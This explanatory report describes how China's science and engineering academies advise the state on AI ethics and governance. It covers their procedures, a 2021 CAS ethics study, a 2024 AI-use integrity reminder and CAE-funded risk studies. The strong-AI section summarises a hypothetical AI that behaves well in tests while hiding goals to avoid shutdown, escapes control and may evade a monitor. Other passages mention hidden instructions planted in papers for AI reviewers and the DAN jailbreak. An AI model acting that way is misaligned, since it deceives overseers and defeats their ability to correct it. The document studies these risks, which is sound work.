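# How the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering advise on AI ethics and governance

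## How the two academies produce advice

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) are China's national academies for science and engineering. Their members, called academicians, hold the country's highest academic title in those fields for life. Both academies advise the leadership of the Communist Party and the government on many subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI). Bodies inside CAS have written research ethics guidance that also covers AI, and CAE has paid for studies of AI's risks and of how the state might regulate it. The academies' procedures for producing advice determine who chooses the question, who reads the answer first and how much of it becomes public.

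The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a telecoms research institute, are separate from the two academies, despite their similar names.

### What CAS and CAE are

CAS runs research institutes and a university, which share teaching staff and research work under the university's charter (2016). It also houses the CAS Academic Divisions (CASAD), the body of academicians that advises the state. The Divisions date from 1955, and the editors who introduce Wang Yangzong's *On the Original Mission and Historical Contribution of the Academic Divisions* (2025) call them China's highest advisory body on science and technology. Most CAS employees are not academicians, and an academician need not work for CAS. Hu Haiyan, for example, chairs the Divisions' Scientific Ethical Construction Committee but is a professor at the Beijing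 Institute of Technology. A headline that attributes a view on AI to "CAS" may therefore be reporting the view of a laboratory, a committee of academicians or one professor.

CAE has no comparable network of laboratories. It consists of a headquarters, a Strategic Consulting Centre and its academicians, who keep their posts at universities, institutes and companies. In its accounts for 2025, CAE (2026) describes itself as an honorary and advisory institution of ministerial rank, directly under the State Council, China's cabinet.

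Both academies elect new academicians every two years, and nobody can apply. When the academies rewrote their charters in 2014, they took the right to nominate away from ministries, local governments, research institutes and universities, as Sun Zifa (2014) reported for the China News Service. That left nomination to sitting academicians and academic societies. In the 2015 round, according to CAE's election flow chart (2015), staff checked each nominee's eligibility, and the academicians of the relevant division (CAE groups its members by field) cut the list in a first review. CAE then published the remaining names and investigated complaints. After a second review, the division voted, and then the whole membership did. The presidium, CAE's standing leadership, examined the results after each ballot. In 2015, CAS also barred civil servants and Party officials from standing, according to *China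 Urges Academicians to Observe Laws, Ethics* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2016).

Under CAE's election rules (2014), a candidate needs a major invention or research result with visible practical effect, a creative solution to a key problem in a large engineering project, or a founding role in an important field. CASAD looks for systematic and creative achievements in science and technology. Neither standard requires expertise in law or ethics, so academicians who write about how to govern AI may have none. The 2025 elections added 73 domestic academicians at CAS, bringing its total to 908, and 71 at CAE, according to Wang Xiaoyu's *Science, engineering academies add members* (2025).

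Academicians elect new members, but the Party and the state appoint the academies' leaders. In July 2026 CAE announced a new president, Zhang Yuzhuo, and new vice-presidents, based on a notice from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council (Caixin, 2026). Zhang came from the commission that supervises China's large state-owned companies. He also heads CAE's Party group, the committee of Party members that leads the institution from within. A few days earlier, Xi Jinping had attended a meeting that brought together the general assemblies of both academies, where he called for technological innovation to advance the country's modernisation, according to People's Daily Online (2026). The academies are expert bodies inside the state, and nobody in the system treats them as outside critics.

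The state's reasons for asking the academies for advice go back to the planned economy. In a 2025 interview with the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, Hu recalled that several hundred scientists proposed 57 major research tasks for the national science plan of 1956 to 1967, and that members of the new Divisions led the case for some of them. Commissioned policy studies came later. The Division of Technological Sciences organised the first consulting projects in the 1980s, which Fang, Li and Lü (2026) consider an important turning point in CAS's development into a think tank. CAS now calls such advice the core mission of its think-tank role. In the preface to its 2026 volume of academicians' advice, it credits the Divisions with initiatives including the founding of CAE. These are the academies' own accounts, and they emphasise successes.

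### A CAE consulting project, step by step

A CAE consulting project is a policy study that CAE funds and an academician usually leads. CAE rewrote the procedure in 2025, in a general regulation on academicians' advisory work and in detailed rules for strategic consulting projects. The detailed rules replaced two sets from 2020. CAE's AI project 2019-ZD-01 is older than all of these rules, so it may have started on somewhat different terms.

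Each year CAE's Consulting Committee compiles a guide to topics. Some topics come from the Central Committee and the State Council, or from CAE's Party group. The Consulting Committee adds broad subjects, ministries and other central bodies send suggestions, and the divisions collect ideas from academicians. An AI topic can therefore come from an academician's concern or from a ministry that wants backing for something it already plans to do, and readers may not be able to tell which from the finished study.

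Projects come in two main sizes.

| | Major project | Key project |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Engineering questions with large effects on the economy and society | Important questions within a field or industry |
| Academicians taking part | At least 10, from at least 3 divisions | At least 5 |
| Length | 1 to 2 years | Up to 1 year |
| Share of sub-studies that other experts may lead | Up to a third | Up to half |
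| Minimum delivery to government | One proposal or report to the Central Committee and State Council | One proposal or report to a ministry, provincial government or similar body |

The Party group can also create emergency projects, for a sudden event or an urgent central decision, and "brand" projects that continue for years. Emergencies are common enough to disrupt planning. CAE aimed for at least 230 projects in 2025 and launched 321. It attributed the excess partly to a batch of projects it rushed out after a Party plenum and partly to smaller budgets for major and key projects.

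The applicant should normally be an academician. In a new field, or one where CAE has no members, a senior outside expert with consulting experience may apply instead. Academicians who do not yet have "senior" status should lead at least one project or sub-study every four years, and new academicians should do so within three years of election. CAE limits each person to two applications a year, only one of which may be for a major project.

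For an ordinary project, the division that manages the field then organises two reviews. One covers whether the study is necessary, whether its plan makes sense and whether the expected results are good enough. The other covers the budget, and the division assigns it to specialists such as the staff of the Strategic Consulting Centre. The Consulting Committee makes a recommendation based on the reviews, and CAE's Party group makes the final decision on what CAE studies.

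Under CAE's rules for the advisory fund (2022), the Ministry of Finance provides the money through CAE's budget, and CAE signs a task agreement with the project's leader and a host institution. The host is usually the leader's own university, institute or company. CAE's rules on host institutions (2024) require it to have its own financial management and internal audit, and a secrecy clearance if the project is classified. In 2025 CAE spent about 501 million of the 607 million yuan available under the budget line that mainly pays for this advice.

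During the study, the team holds workshops and makes field visits. It must also take on extra assignments from CAE, and risks a formal reprimand if it refuses without good reason. Before the study closes, the team files at least one full report and a short version of about 3,000 Chinese characters. Advice reaches the top leadership mainly through two internal series, *Academicians' Proposals* and *CAE Information*. In 2025, CAE sent up 87 of the first and 274 of the second, and by its own count, central leaders endorsed in writing and adopted 78 reports. That count covers every field of engineering and does not identify the reports.

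CAE tells project teams and their hosts to actively seek a written comment from central, ministerial or provincial leaders, or adoption in a ministry's policy. In its call for 2026 projects, a provincial affiliate, CAE's Guangdong strategy institute (2025), offered 1 to 2 million yuan for each major project and required at least one favourable written comment from a leader at national, ministerial or provincial level. This keeps researchers close to questions that officials can act on, but it also gives them a reason to avoid conclusions that no leader would want to sign. Readers of the published work cannot see what the researchers left out.

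When a project ends, the division reviews its results for completion of the task, social benefit and academic influence, while specialists check the accounts. The Consulting Committee confirms the verdict. If a project fails either review three times, CAE terminates it, recovers the unspent money and bars its leader from applying for two years.

CAE allows teams to release results "prudently" and within a limited range, subject to secrecy rules. Teams can do this through journals such as CAE's own *Strategic Study of CAE*, through books or at academic meetings. CAE normally keeps the copyright in the results. The 2025 rules do not require the full report to be published or include a stage for public comment. A journal article from a CAE project may therefore contain only part of the advice that officials received.

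### The route at CAS

CAS conducts consultation through its Academic Divisions, and its institutes serve mainly as hosts. CASAD's *Consultation and Evaluation* page lists projects that the Divisions start themselves, suggestions from members, tasks that others entrust to them, and advice on regional and local development. This mix of work initiated from below and ordered from above is similar to CAE's.

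In 2016 the physicist Chen Hesheng proposed a one-year study of how computing could serve frontier and interdisciplinary research. The Institute of High Energy Physics, as the organising unit, filled in the application form that the Divisions' consultation rules required for every project. One copy went to the Divisions' consultation committee or a standing committee, and the institute kept the other. The form's cover has a space for a secrecy level. In the first section, the applicant had to state the study's purpose, its expected results and where those results would go before the research began.

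The Divisions' working bureau numbers the applications and organises both consultations and elections. The finished work consists of consultation reports and academicians' proposals, which CAS has collected in yearly public volumes since 2009. Hu's committee handles ethics separately from the consultation committee, commissioning several ethics studies each year and holding an annual symposium. The same person can work in both channels. Hu, for example, has led a consulting project since 2024 on training leading talent for the defence industry.

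### How far a text speaks for an academy

Texts about AI that carry an academy's name differ widely in how strongly the academy endorses them. Four kinds are common, and they rank as follows by institutional backing, which has no bearing on the quality of their arguments.

Documents that an academy body issues in its own name rank highest. An example is the CAS Research Integrity Committee's guidance for the staff and students of CAS institutes. The rank depends on who issued the document. Issuing it commits that body within its remit, but does not make it the view of all 908 academicians.

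A paper from an academy-funded project comes next. The academy accepted the topic and paid for the work, and CAE also reviewed the results, but the wording and argument are the authors' own. The funding note shows whether a paper is of this kind. CAE requires every project result to display the project's name and number prominently. CAS funding notes need a closer reading, because CAS also funds ordinary science as a research employer. Only a grant from its Academic Divisions or one of their committees points to commissioned advice.

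A paper that merely appears in an academy's journal has weaker backing still. Teng, Wang and Wang's *Ethics and Governance of General Models* (2022) looks official at first sight because it appeared in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, under the heading of policy and management research. It recommends ethical controls over the whole life of large general-purpose AI models. But its authors worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, and its funding line names that laboratory, Shanghai's science and technology commission and the National Natural Science Foundation, but neither academy. CAS's backing extends only to the journal editors' decision to publish the paper.

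An academician's interview is the least official form of advice. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), the CAE academician Wu Hequan discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. He wanted graded permissions, a record of everything an agent does, and a human decision before an agent acts on its plan. CAE reposted the piece on its English website under "CAE in Media", which makes it look official. But the interview names no project or funder, and the advice is Wu's own.

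## What CAS has said about AI ethics and research integrity

CAS academicians have funded and debated studies of how society should govern AI. CAS administrators have set rules for researchers who build AI or use it in their own work, and these rules are much more specific than the studies.

### Who does what

Three CAS committees with similar names share this work. Hu Haiyan's Scientific Ethical Construction Committee, part of the Academic Divisions, has commissioned studies on subjects such as the ethics of digital technology, research on human embryos and the causes of misconduct in information science, according to China Science Daily's *Let the Scientists' Spirit Guide Technology Towards Good* (2026). The committee also receives complaints that academicians have broken ethics rules, but it asks their employers to establish the facts.

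The CAS Research Integrity Committee issues guidance, and its office investigates ethics complaints against an institute as a whole or against its top leaders.

The CAS Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees the review of research projects for ethical risk. CAS's Party group set out the committee's role in the *Implementing Opinion on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, issued on a trial basis in October 2022 to carry out a directive from the central Party and government offices. The Party group told institutes in AI, the life sciences and other sensitive fields to set up their own ethics committees and register them with the CAS committee. A registration lasts three years. An institute without one may not take on projects in sensitive areas, and every institute must report on its ethics work by 31 January each year.

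The Party group's list of sensitive areas does not include AI itself, but much AI research involves at least one area that is listed, such as privacy, people's freedom to make their own decisions, fairness towards a particular group, or personal data. A project that trains a model on patients' records would need approval, while one that proves a theorem about neural networks probably would not. The researcher must obtain approval before the work starts. The institute's committee normally meets and votes, and a researcher who disagrees with its decision can appeal to that committee and then to the CAS committee. For projects on the state's list of high-risk activities, the CAS committee has experts check the institute's decision again.

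Breaking these rules counts as research misconduct. At the Academic Divisions' 2019 ethics symposium, the biologist Chang Zengyi of Peking University had argued against mixing ethics with integrity (Fang Quyun, Guangming Daily, 2019). He said that views on ethics change as people come to understand a technology, whereas integrity is a professional duty that needs clear rules. The Party group's examples of violations partly address his concern because they are all procedural, such as lying to a review committee or starting sensitive work without approval, and none covers a researcher who causes harm while following an approved plan.

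CAS's administrators nevertheless handle AI ethics and research integrity together. CAS's supervision and audit website lists a 2025 meeting on both subjects. In May 2026 the CAS Institute of Physics circulated new trial measures on AI ethics review in a bulletin otherwise about Party discipline.

### The 2021 study

Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021) published *Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems* in the academy's *Bulletin* with a grant from the Academic Divisions (XBKJLL2018001). Tan, an academician, and Zhang Zhaoxiang worked on computer vision at the CAS Institute of Automation, and Zhang Jiyu taught law at Renmin University. Hu told China Science Daily that academicians' knowledge of research helps them avoid empty talk when they write about ethics. Some parts of the study avoid it better than others.

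The paper begins by classifying AI using four categories from the philosopher James Moor. Machines in the first category merely have ethical effects, and those in the second have safety built into their design. Machines in the third, more advanced category could apply ethical rules to new circumstances. The fourth category is the "full" ethical agent, which would make moral decisions with free will, as a person does. The paper excludes full ethical agents from its analysis and treats all other AI as a tool.

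Their reason is that responsibility depends on free will, not on what a thing can do. They cite Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*, which takes free will as its starting point. They argue that today's AI may act like a person in some settings, but it has no free will, so it cannot bear responsibility.

The paper asserts that today's AI lacks free will but does not defend the claim. If behaviour cannot show that a machine has free will, as the paper holds, it cannot easily show that the machine lacks it, and the paper offers no other test. It limits this conclusion to "the current stage" of AI without explaining what would end that stage. Many philosophers also define free will partly by function, as the ability to weigh reasons and act on them, and on that definition more capable AI would weaken the argument. Company law also poses a difficulty for the argument, since courts hold companies liable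 although a company has no will apart from that of the people who run it.

The conclusion is easier to defend on practical grounds, which hold whether or not machines have free will. A program cannot pay compensation or fear prison, and if a court blamed the program, its maker might escape liability. But calling AI a tool does not settle whether the designer, the operator or the user should be held responsible for a particular harm. It also leaves open whether people could wrong an AI system, since adults owe a great deal to newborn babies, who have no responsibilities.

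The paper then gives a non-exhaustive list of ten risks. AI can endanger life and health, discriminate, invade privacy, make decisions that nobody can explain, and take away people's jobs or their rights at work. Companies can use algorithms to collude. Fake news and targeted messages can distort politics, and whoever controls the algorithms that assess borrowers or criminal suspects gains power over those people. The other two risks are security failures, such as data leaks or halted production lines, and the misuse of AI weapons.

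Both named cases come from the United States. One is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018, which the paper attributes to Uber's decision to make the software ignore objects it classified as leaves or plastic bags. The other is Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to target voters. The paper names no Chinese company or agency as a source of harm. Privacy gets one sentence and no example, although Tan's own field is biometrics, which includes face recognition. The list also omits the risk, raised by Zhang Zhaoxiang at the 2019 symposium, that young people might find machines that adapt to them more comfortable company than other people. It doesn't include loss of control over more advanced AI either.

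The paper distinguishes two approaches to governance, following *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. The "opposition" approach starts from conflicts between AI and human rights or welfare, and sets requirements for AI systems and their developers. The paper's examples include the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. The "systems" approach treats AI as one part of a system that also includes people, laws, infrastructure and social norms, any of which a government can adjust. Suppose a bank's model unfairly rejects loan applicants from one region. A regulator following the opposition approach would make the bank correct the model, while one following the systems approach could also have the bank train loan officers to question the score, or give applicants a right of appeal.

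The paper favours the systems approach and finds elements of it in China's 2019 AI governance principles. The approach gives regulators more options, but it could also hold developers too lightly to account. Training the loan officers may be cheaper than repairing the model, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between the two or deciding who pays. It combines the approach with China's "inclusive and prudent" policy on new industries, under which regulators leave room for growth but protect safety and the rights existing law recognises. This policy offers less protection against harms the law does not yet cover.

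The recommendations cover education, ethical norms, technology, law and international cooperation. The more concrete ones call for AI institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, a national committee to assess new applications regularly, and lawmakers to regulate self-driving cars. The recommendations also include lifelong education for workers whom AI may displace. Those on international standards also have a commercial aim, which is to get Chinese patents into the standards and give Chinese companies an advantage.

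Much of the rest of the study is general. For algorithm audits, certification and checks for faulty datasets, it recommends only research into when such measures would be necessary, which leaves a central regulatory question open. It supports technical work on privacy, security, explainability and fairness but does not discuss what developers should do when these goals conflict. None of its recommendations has a cost or a deadline. A year later, CAS's Party group told AI institutes to set up ethics committees, citing the central directive and not this study.

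### The 2024 integrity reminder

On 10 September 2024, the CAS Research Integrity Committee published an *Integrity Reminder on the Proper Use of AI in Research Activities*, which addresses how researchers may use AI in their own work. The committee had issued a similar reminder on authorship in April 2018, based on prominent problems in the misconduct complaints it received.

Six of the eight points in the AI reminder deal with particular stages of research.

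| Stage | Allowed | Required | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic and reading the literature | Tracking new research; collecting and sorting references | Judging whether AI output is true, accurate and reliable | Unverified AI-written surveys, topic proposals or literature reviews |
| Writing applications | Including AI-generated content | Taking responsibility for the content and declaring it | Unverified AI-written applications |
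| Collecting and using data | AI-generated simulated or test data; statistical analysis with AI | Declaring both uses | Presenting AI-generated data as experimental data |
| Making figures, audio and video | Help from AI | Labelling generated content and declaring the use of AI | Having AI generate the material directly |
| Writing up results | Organising existing theory, materials and methods; polishing, translation and format checks | Declaring the use of AI, under the general rule below | AI output as the core innovation; AI-written papers or reference lists |
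| Peer review | No use named | Keeping review material off tools that the organiser has not approved | AI-written reviews |

The other two points apply throughout. Researchers must declare each tool's name and version, and when and how they used it, in a note, the acknowledgements, the references or an appendix. They should also use only services registered with the Chinese state, which excludes unregistered foreign models. The committee opposes uses that endanger data security, infringe intellectual property or leak private information.

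A doctoral student at a CAS institute might use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, to help write a paper on water pollution. She may ask it for recent trends and a list of papers, but she has to check that each paper exists and supports the point she cites it for. If the LLM drafts two paragraphs of background, she can apparently keep them once she has verified and declared them, because the committee opposes only unverified reviews. She cannot have it write an entire review article, even if she checks every sentence.

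Before her sensors are ready, she has the LLM generate a thousand artificial readings to test her analysis code. The committee allows this if she declares it. If the sensors later fail for a week and she fills the gap in her results with unmarked artificial readings, she has presented AI-generated data as experimental data. At the end she asks the LLM to polish her English, which the committee also allows. She should declare this too, because the general rule covers it even though the point on writing does not mention disclosure. Her statement should give the LLM's name and version, the dates, and all three uses.

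The rule on figures is harder to apply. If the student runs LLM-written plotting code on her real data, that looks like assistance. But if an image generator draws a diagram of a river basin and she corrects it by hand, the committee's wording doesn't make clear whether this is assistance or direct generation.

The committee addressed the reminder to CAS's own staff and students, so on a plain reading it does not cover academicians who work elsewhere, including Hu. The committee asked institutes to provide training suited to their disciplines. Institutes can also adopt such guidance as their own, as the CAS Institute of Applied Ecology in Shenyang did with the authorship reminder. But the AI reminder includes no penalties, even for undeclared polishing, and no way to check declarations. A student who passes off artificial readings as measurements could still face ordinary misconduct rules,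 because that is fabrication. Global Times' *New Academic AI Guidelines Aim to Curb Research Misconduct* (2024), which CAS reposted, quoted a CAS researcher and a CAS student who both supported ethical rules for AI use, but neither discussed how CAS would enforce them.

### Hu's three tasks and the ethics symposia

Hu proposed a stronger incentive in his 2025 interview with the *Bulletin*: institutions should include ethics in job assessments and promotion criteria. This was part of building better capacity to govern, one of three tasks he named for ethics governance, along with wider education and more research. It would give staff a career reason to comply, but it would do less about graduate students, who worried him most. He feared they would write their theses with DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM that the students saw as a convenient writing tool.

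Hu said that all medical degrees in China cover ethics, but that degrees in science, engineering and agriculture may not. Universities lack both teachers for dedicated ethics courses and specialists who can build ethics into their own subjects. He wanted research on products already changing daily life, such as self-driving cars and machine translation, and urged universities, institutes and companies to work on it together.

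The Scientific Ethical Construction Committee's main public forum for these questions is a symposium that began in 2011. Its themes have included genetically modified organisms, stem cells, open science and AI ethics. In October 2024 the committee held the symposium's first international edition, organised by two CAS bodies, according to CASAD's *2024 Science and Technology International Ethics Symposium Held in Shanghai* (2024). More than ten foreign scholars attended. Hu said in the interview that the participants reached several points of consensus on AI and the life sciences, but he did not say what they were.

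The 2025 meeting, held in Beijing on 26 September, was about research integrity in the age of AI. CASAD's *Symposium on Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) gives a fuller account. Hu warned that tools for detecting AI-generated text lag behind the tools that generate it, and that traditional plagiarism checks are becoming less effective. Mei Hong, a CAS academician and professor at Peking University, added that generative AI makes fraud much easier to commit, and harder to spot because the output is fluent and well formatted. Tan worried about the long-term damage if false content enters the scholarly literature undetected.

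The 2024 reminder relies on researchers to report their own use of AI, so weak detection is a particular problem for it. If nobody can identify undeclared AI text, researchers who report their use invite scrutiny that dishonest ones avoid.

Mei also asked who is responsible when an LLM invents something, and whether it is an honest mistake or the user's fault. The reminder gives CAS researchers a partial answer, since it holds applicants responsible for AI-generated content in their applications. CASAD's *Academics Address Risks of AI Misuse* (2025) reports that Tan, at a conference on research integrity in December 2025, called for a clearer statement of all researchers' primary responsibility as users of AI and for standard forms of disclosure. The conference also released a guideline for academic publishing, separate from the CAS reminder, that requires authors to verify every AI-supplied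 citation by hand.

Mei also gave the example of authors hiding an instruction in a paper so that an AI reviewer will praise it. A ban on AI-written reviews, like the one in the reminder, would stop this from working if reviewers followed it. Mei's own proposals in Beijing were broader: more theory and case studies, ethics education and AI training for researchers, and international consensus.

On 27 November 2026 Mei also became the first president of a national society for science and technology ethics, which is not a CAS body. The China Association for Science and Technology supervises the society, and its secretariat is at Fudan University, Gao Yali (2026) reported for China Science Daily. Mei said that the society would work on ethics norms and standards and provide professional advice, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation*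 (2026). At the society's first annual meeting, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, complained that ethical proposals contain principles but no specific yardsticks and so are hard to put into practice, Liu Yin (2026) reported for Science and Technology Daily. Much of the 2021 study is open to the same criticism.

The Scientific Ethical Construction Committee planned its second international symposium for the same month in Haikou, Hainan. CASAD's *2026 International Symposium on Ethics in Science and Technology* (2026), a September notice, lists a CAS research centre and Hainan Medical University as the organisers. As of early December 2026, no readily available public report showed that the meeting had taken place or issued a statement.

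## What CAE's commissioned studies say about AI risk and regulation

The AI studies that CAE has funded are more technical than the CAS ethics work, and some address machines that might escape human control. An early group came from a major consulting project, 2019-ZD-01, which CAE launched in March 2019 (Zhu and Wang, 2021, *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence*). *Strategic Study of CAE* published the project's papers together in June 2021.

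### Safety and self-reliance in one project

The project's title combines the safety of new-generation AI with China's ability to develop and control the technology independently. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the papers use it broadly. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* (2021), Fang, Shi and colleagues warned of AI-driven malware and online deception, and recommended that China upgrade its capacity for attack and defence. Zhu and Wang's "content security" covers whether information meets political, legal and moral requirements, so it includes censorship.

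In *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2021) judged that China designed chips almost as well as the leading countries but was two generations behind in making them. Chinese developers also relied heavily on foreign open-source software. The team wanted the domestic market to run entirely on Chinese AI hardware.

By these standards, a hospital's AI system could be unsafe because it misdiagnoses patients, hackers can alter it, or a foreign supplier can cut off its chips. These problems need very different remedies. Switching to Chinese chips, for example, would not make the diagnoses more accurate.

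Three senior researchers connect the papers on risk and regulation. Gao Wen is the last author of the project's papers on strong AI and on ethics regulation. Neither paper names the project's overall head. Gao is a CAE academician and leads a newer consulting project on AI and earth observation, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Launch Meeting of the International Cooperation Strategic Consultation Project* (2026). Huang Tiejun co-wrote the strong-AI paper. Fang Binxing was first author of the cyberattack paper, and his group later produced CAE-funded work on large language models.

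### Strong AI and the limits of testing

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define strong AI as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, whereas weak AI needs a separate system for each. They also associate strong AI with consciousness and values of its own.

The paper records four Chinese scientists' conflicting views on whether to pursue strong AI. Zhang Bo argued in 2018 that existing methods were flawed and that real AI was still far away. Xu Zongben said in 2020 that autonomous intelligence would take decades and that the basic obstacles were mathematical. Zhou Zhihua objected to the goal itself, writing in 2018 that recent progress had come from weak AI, that mainstream researchers were not aiming for strong AI, and that the worries about strong AI were a reason not to try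 to build it. In the next issue of the same magazine, Huang replied that people could not stop at weak AI because nothing would halt the evolution of intelligence.

The paper doesn't openly take a side in the dispute, but its advice is in line with Huang's view. It calls for the world's scientists to work together on strong AI and for China to train more specialists. It doesn't respond to Zhou's suggestion that researchers should leave strong AI alone.

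The paper identifies three sources of risk. The first is that nobody can interpret the system. If a brain-like machine diagnosed patients, doctors could estimate its reliability from statistics but would not know which facts about a patient had led to a diagnosis. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. The paper's examples are a European rocket launch that failed because data exceeded the number of bits the hardware could handle, and the Wall Street "flash crash", which the paper attributes to a false assumption in automated trading. The third is a conscious system that people cannot control. It could redesign itself, and each version could design the next more efficiently, until people no longer understood it. The rocket failure and the crash both involved ordinary software, and the paper gives no comparable case for the third source.

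They would assess a system by its ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability, they borrow Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape in which higher ground represents tasks that are harder for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when computers can design AI themselves. For motivation, they ask whether a system that surpasses people would still obey them. For behaviour, they compare people to an employer and the AI to an agent that can form its own strategy. They give no scores or thresholds for any of the three.

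The paper's most important argument is about behaviour. Engineers normally test a machine and infer from good results that it will keep working. That is reasonable if the machine does not choose its behaviour with the test in mind. But suppose a strong AI has a goal its developers would reject, and knows that they would switch it off if they found out. This gives it a reason to behave well, but only until they can no longer switch it off. A harmless system and one hiding such a goal could therefore pass the same early tests, so Liu Yuqing and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot establish later reliability.

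The argument requires a system that has goals and can predict how people will react, but the system need not be conscious. A regulator who waited for signs of consciousness might therefore act too late, although the authors expect the danger to begin once AI is both conscious and more capable than people.

The paper proposes that developers write explicit rules for individual actions during research, because the part of the system that holds its values would be too complex to restrict directly. A separate monitor would follow sequences of actions and interrupt any that conflicted with human values. This would provide continuing protection after testing ended, but a very capable system might find a harmful sequence that the monitor did not recognise. The paper also calls for standard model components, training methods, datasets and safety requirements. It supports the first two mainly because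 standard parts run faster and are easier to reuse. It recommends research that would let strong AI develop "autonomous consciousness" as people do, although it lists uncontrollable consciousness among the three sources of risk.

For later stages they describe four ways to shape a system's motives, all from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

- Developers could specify rules or goals directly. But a system told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles.
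- They could give the system modest ambitions, so that it limits its own activity.
- They could start with an agent that already has good motives and increase its abilities, though its motives might change along the way.
- They could give the system a procedure for working out its own standards.

The paper also suggests instilling human values through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for desired behaviour, or through repeated selection among randomly generated rules. It concedes that human values evolved over many thousands of years and would be very hard to reproduce.

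The authors also take from Bostrom the idea of the "treacherous turn", the moment when a system stops cooperating because it no longer needs to. The paper mainly summarizes such ideas for Chinese engineers and policymakers. It reports no experiments and does not rank the safeguards. It forecast that brain research would supply the design for future neural networks within about 20 years, relying on a review that Huang wrote with two colleagues, one of whom is also an author of this paper. Since then, LLMs have become much more general without copying the brain in that way. Still, the authors warn that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe, a risk that the CAS study of the same year left out.

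### Regulating in stages

Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, examined more immediate problems, such as forged voices and faces, leaked personal data, biased algorithms and unclear liability for self-driving cars. They found that Chinese policy concentrated on promoting the industry as a whole and gave too little guidance on particular technologies. CAE funded the paper through 2019-ZD-01 and through 2019-XZ-46, a project on ethics in engineering and technology.

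They proposed widening ethics work in three stages. The first covers faults in the technology itself, such as algorithms that nobody can explain. The second covers relations between people online, including unequal access to AI. The third covers society as a whole, including loss of public trust, the financial effects of digital currency, and lethal autonomous weapons.

Researchers can use these stages to organise their work, but the stages have a serious weakness as a timetable for regulation. The paper says that forged videos and leaked data are already damaging public trust, yet it leaves the trust crisis to the third stage. It also gives no dates or events that would move regulators from one stage to the next.

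Their five recommendations are more practical:

1. Ethics, policy and law should work together. Ethics would guide choices early, policy would adjust the pace of development, and law would set the minimum standard.
2. The government should try out model rules and regulatory sandboxes before it writes strict new laws.
3. Experts, engineers, investors and ordinary people should all have room to debate AI openly.
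4. The state, industries and research institutions should each have ethics committees.
5. China should help write international rules, partly to gain opportunities for its companies.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under simplified entry rules while the regulator keeps the risk within limits. A city might, for example, allow twenty driverless delivery vans on a few streets and require the company to report every accident. The paper favours sandboxes because strict rules could discourage small firms. But it does not specify who would set the limits, who would compensate an injured pedestrian, or what result would end the trial.

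Liu Lu and colleagues call for open debate in stronger terms than most official language on AI ethics. They argue that if only some groups speak, the resulting norms may misjudge the risks. They want to learn from the public which technologies are acceptable, but they propose no hearings or duty to publish evidence, and they expect debate to stay within shared social values. In the same CAE project, Zhu and Wang proposed a large simulator for "attack and defence" in public opinion, which would help the government detect sensitive shifts. People may be less frank about AI if they know that officials monitor their opinions in this way.

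### Scoring the risks of LLMs

In its later work, Fang's group tries to give regulators a way to calculate AI risk. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* that governments have largely agreed to regulate AI according to risk but lack tools for measuring it.

CAE paid for this work through project 2025-XZ-08, on a national model for regulating large AI models. In the Chinese funding note, the same entry for CAE consulting projects also lists project 2024-GD-04, on LLM compliance in Guangdong. The English note swaps the two titles. No other readily available record confirms who funded the Guangdong project, so its status as CAE work depends on the Chinese note.

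The framework divides risks by what triggers them. Internal risks arise from the model without an attack, and include false statements, bias, overconfidence and leaks of private data. Application risks arise when someone deliberately attacks or misuses the model, for example by corrupting its training data or writing a prompt that gets around its safeguards. The framework covers nine categories and 28 types of risk.

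The division is useful because a developer needs different defences against a mistaken model and a hostile user. Its treatment of mistakes by well-meaning users is less clear, because Jia and colleagues first place these on the application side but later define application risk as requiring intent to attack.

To build the categories, they recorded cases on "risk label cards", standard forms covering what happened, what triggered it, how far it spread, and how hard it was to detect and prevent. One card covers the 2023 "DAN" ("do anything now") prompt, in which users told ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual restrictions. They classed this as an application risk and noted that it required no technical skill.

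Six LLMs, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, filled in the cards. Where their answers differed too much, three human experts reviewed the card. The final set has 523 cards for 2021 to 2024, of which 210 concern the United States and 143 concern China. Unlike the 2021 CAS study, the set includes Chinese cases.

In a trial on 100 cases, this method raised agreement between labels from 0.74, when people worked alone, to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because no human sees the card if all six models make the same mistake.

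A second check has a similar problem. The paper claims that the categories cover more than 85% of risks and classify more than 87% correctly. But in the results table, experts rated these two qualities 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5, with agreement coefficients of 0.85 and 0.87. The percentages seem to come from those coefficients, which measure only how much the experts agreed with one another.

The scoring adapts DREAD, a method for assessing risks in complex systems. Each of its five measures gets a score from 1 to 9. The paper's worked example is a study in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common prescription drugs. Jia and colleagues report that only 54% of the answers matched the scientific consensus, and that experts thought 22% could lead to severe harm or death.

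| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 9 | Wrong answers could kill |
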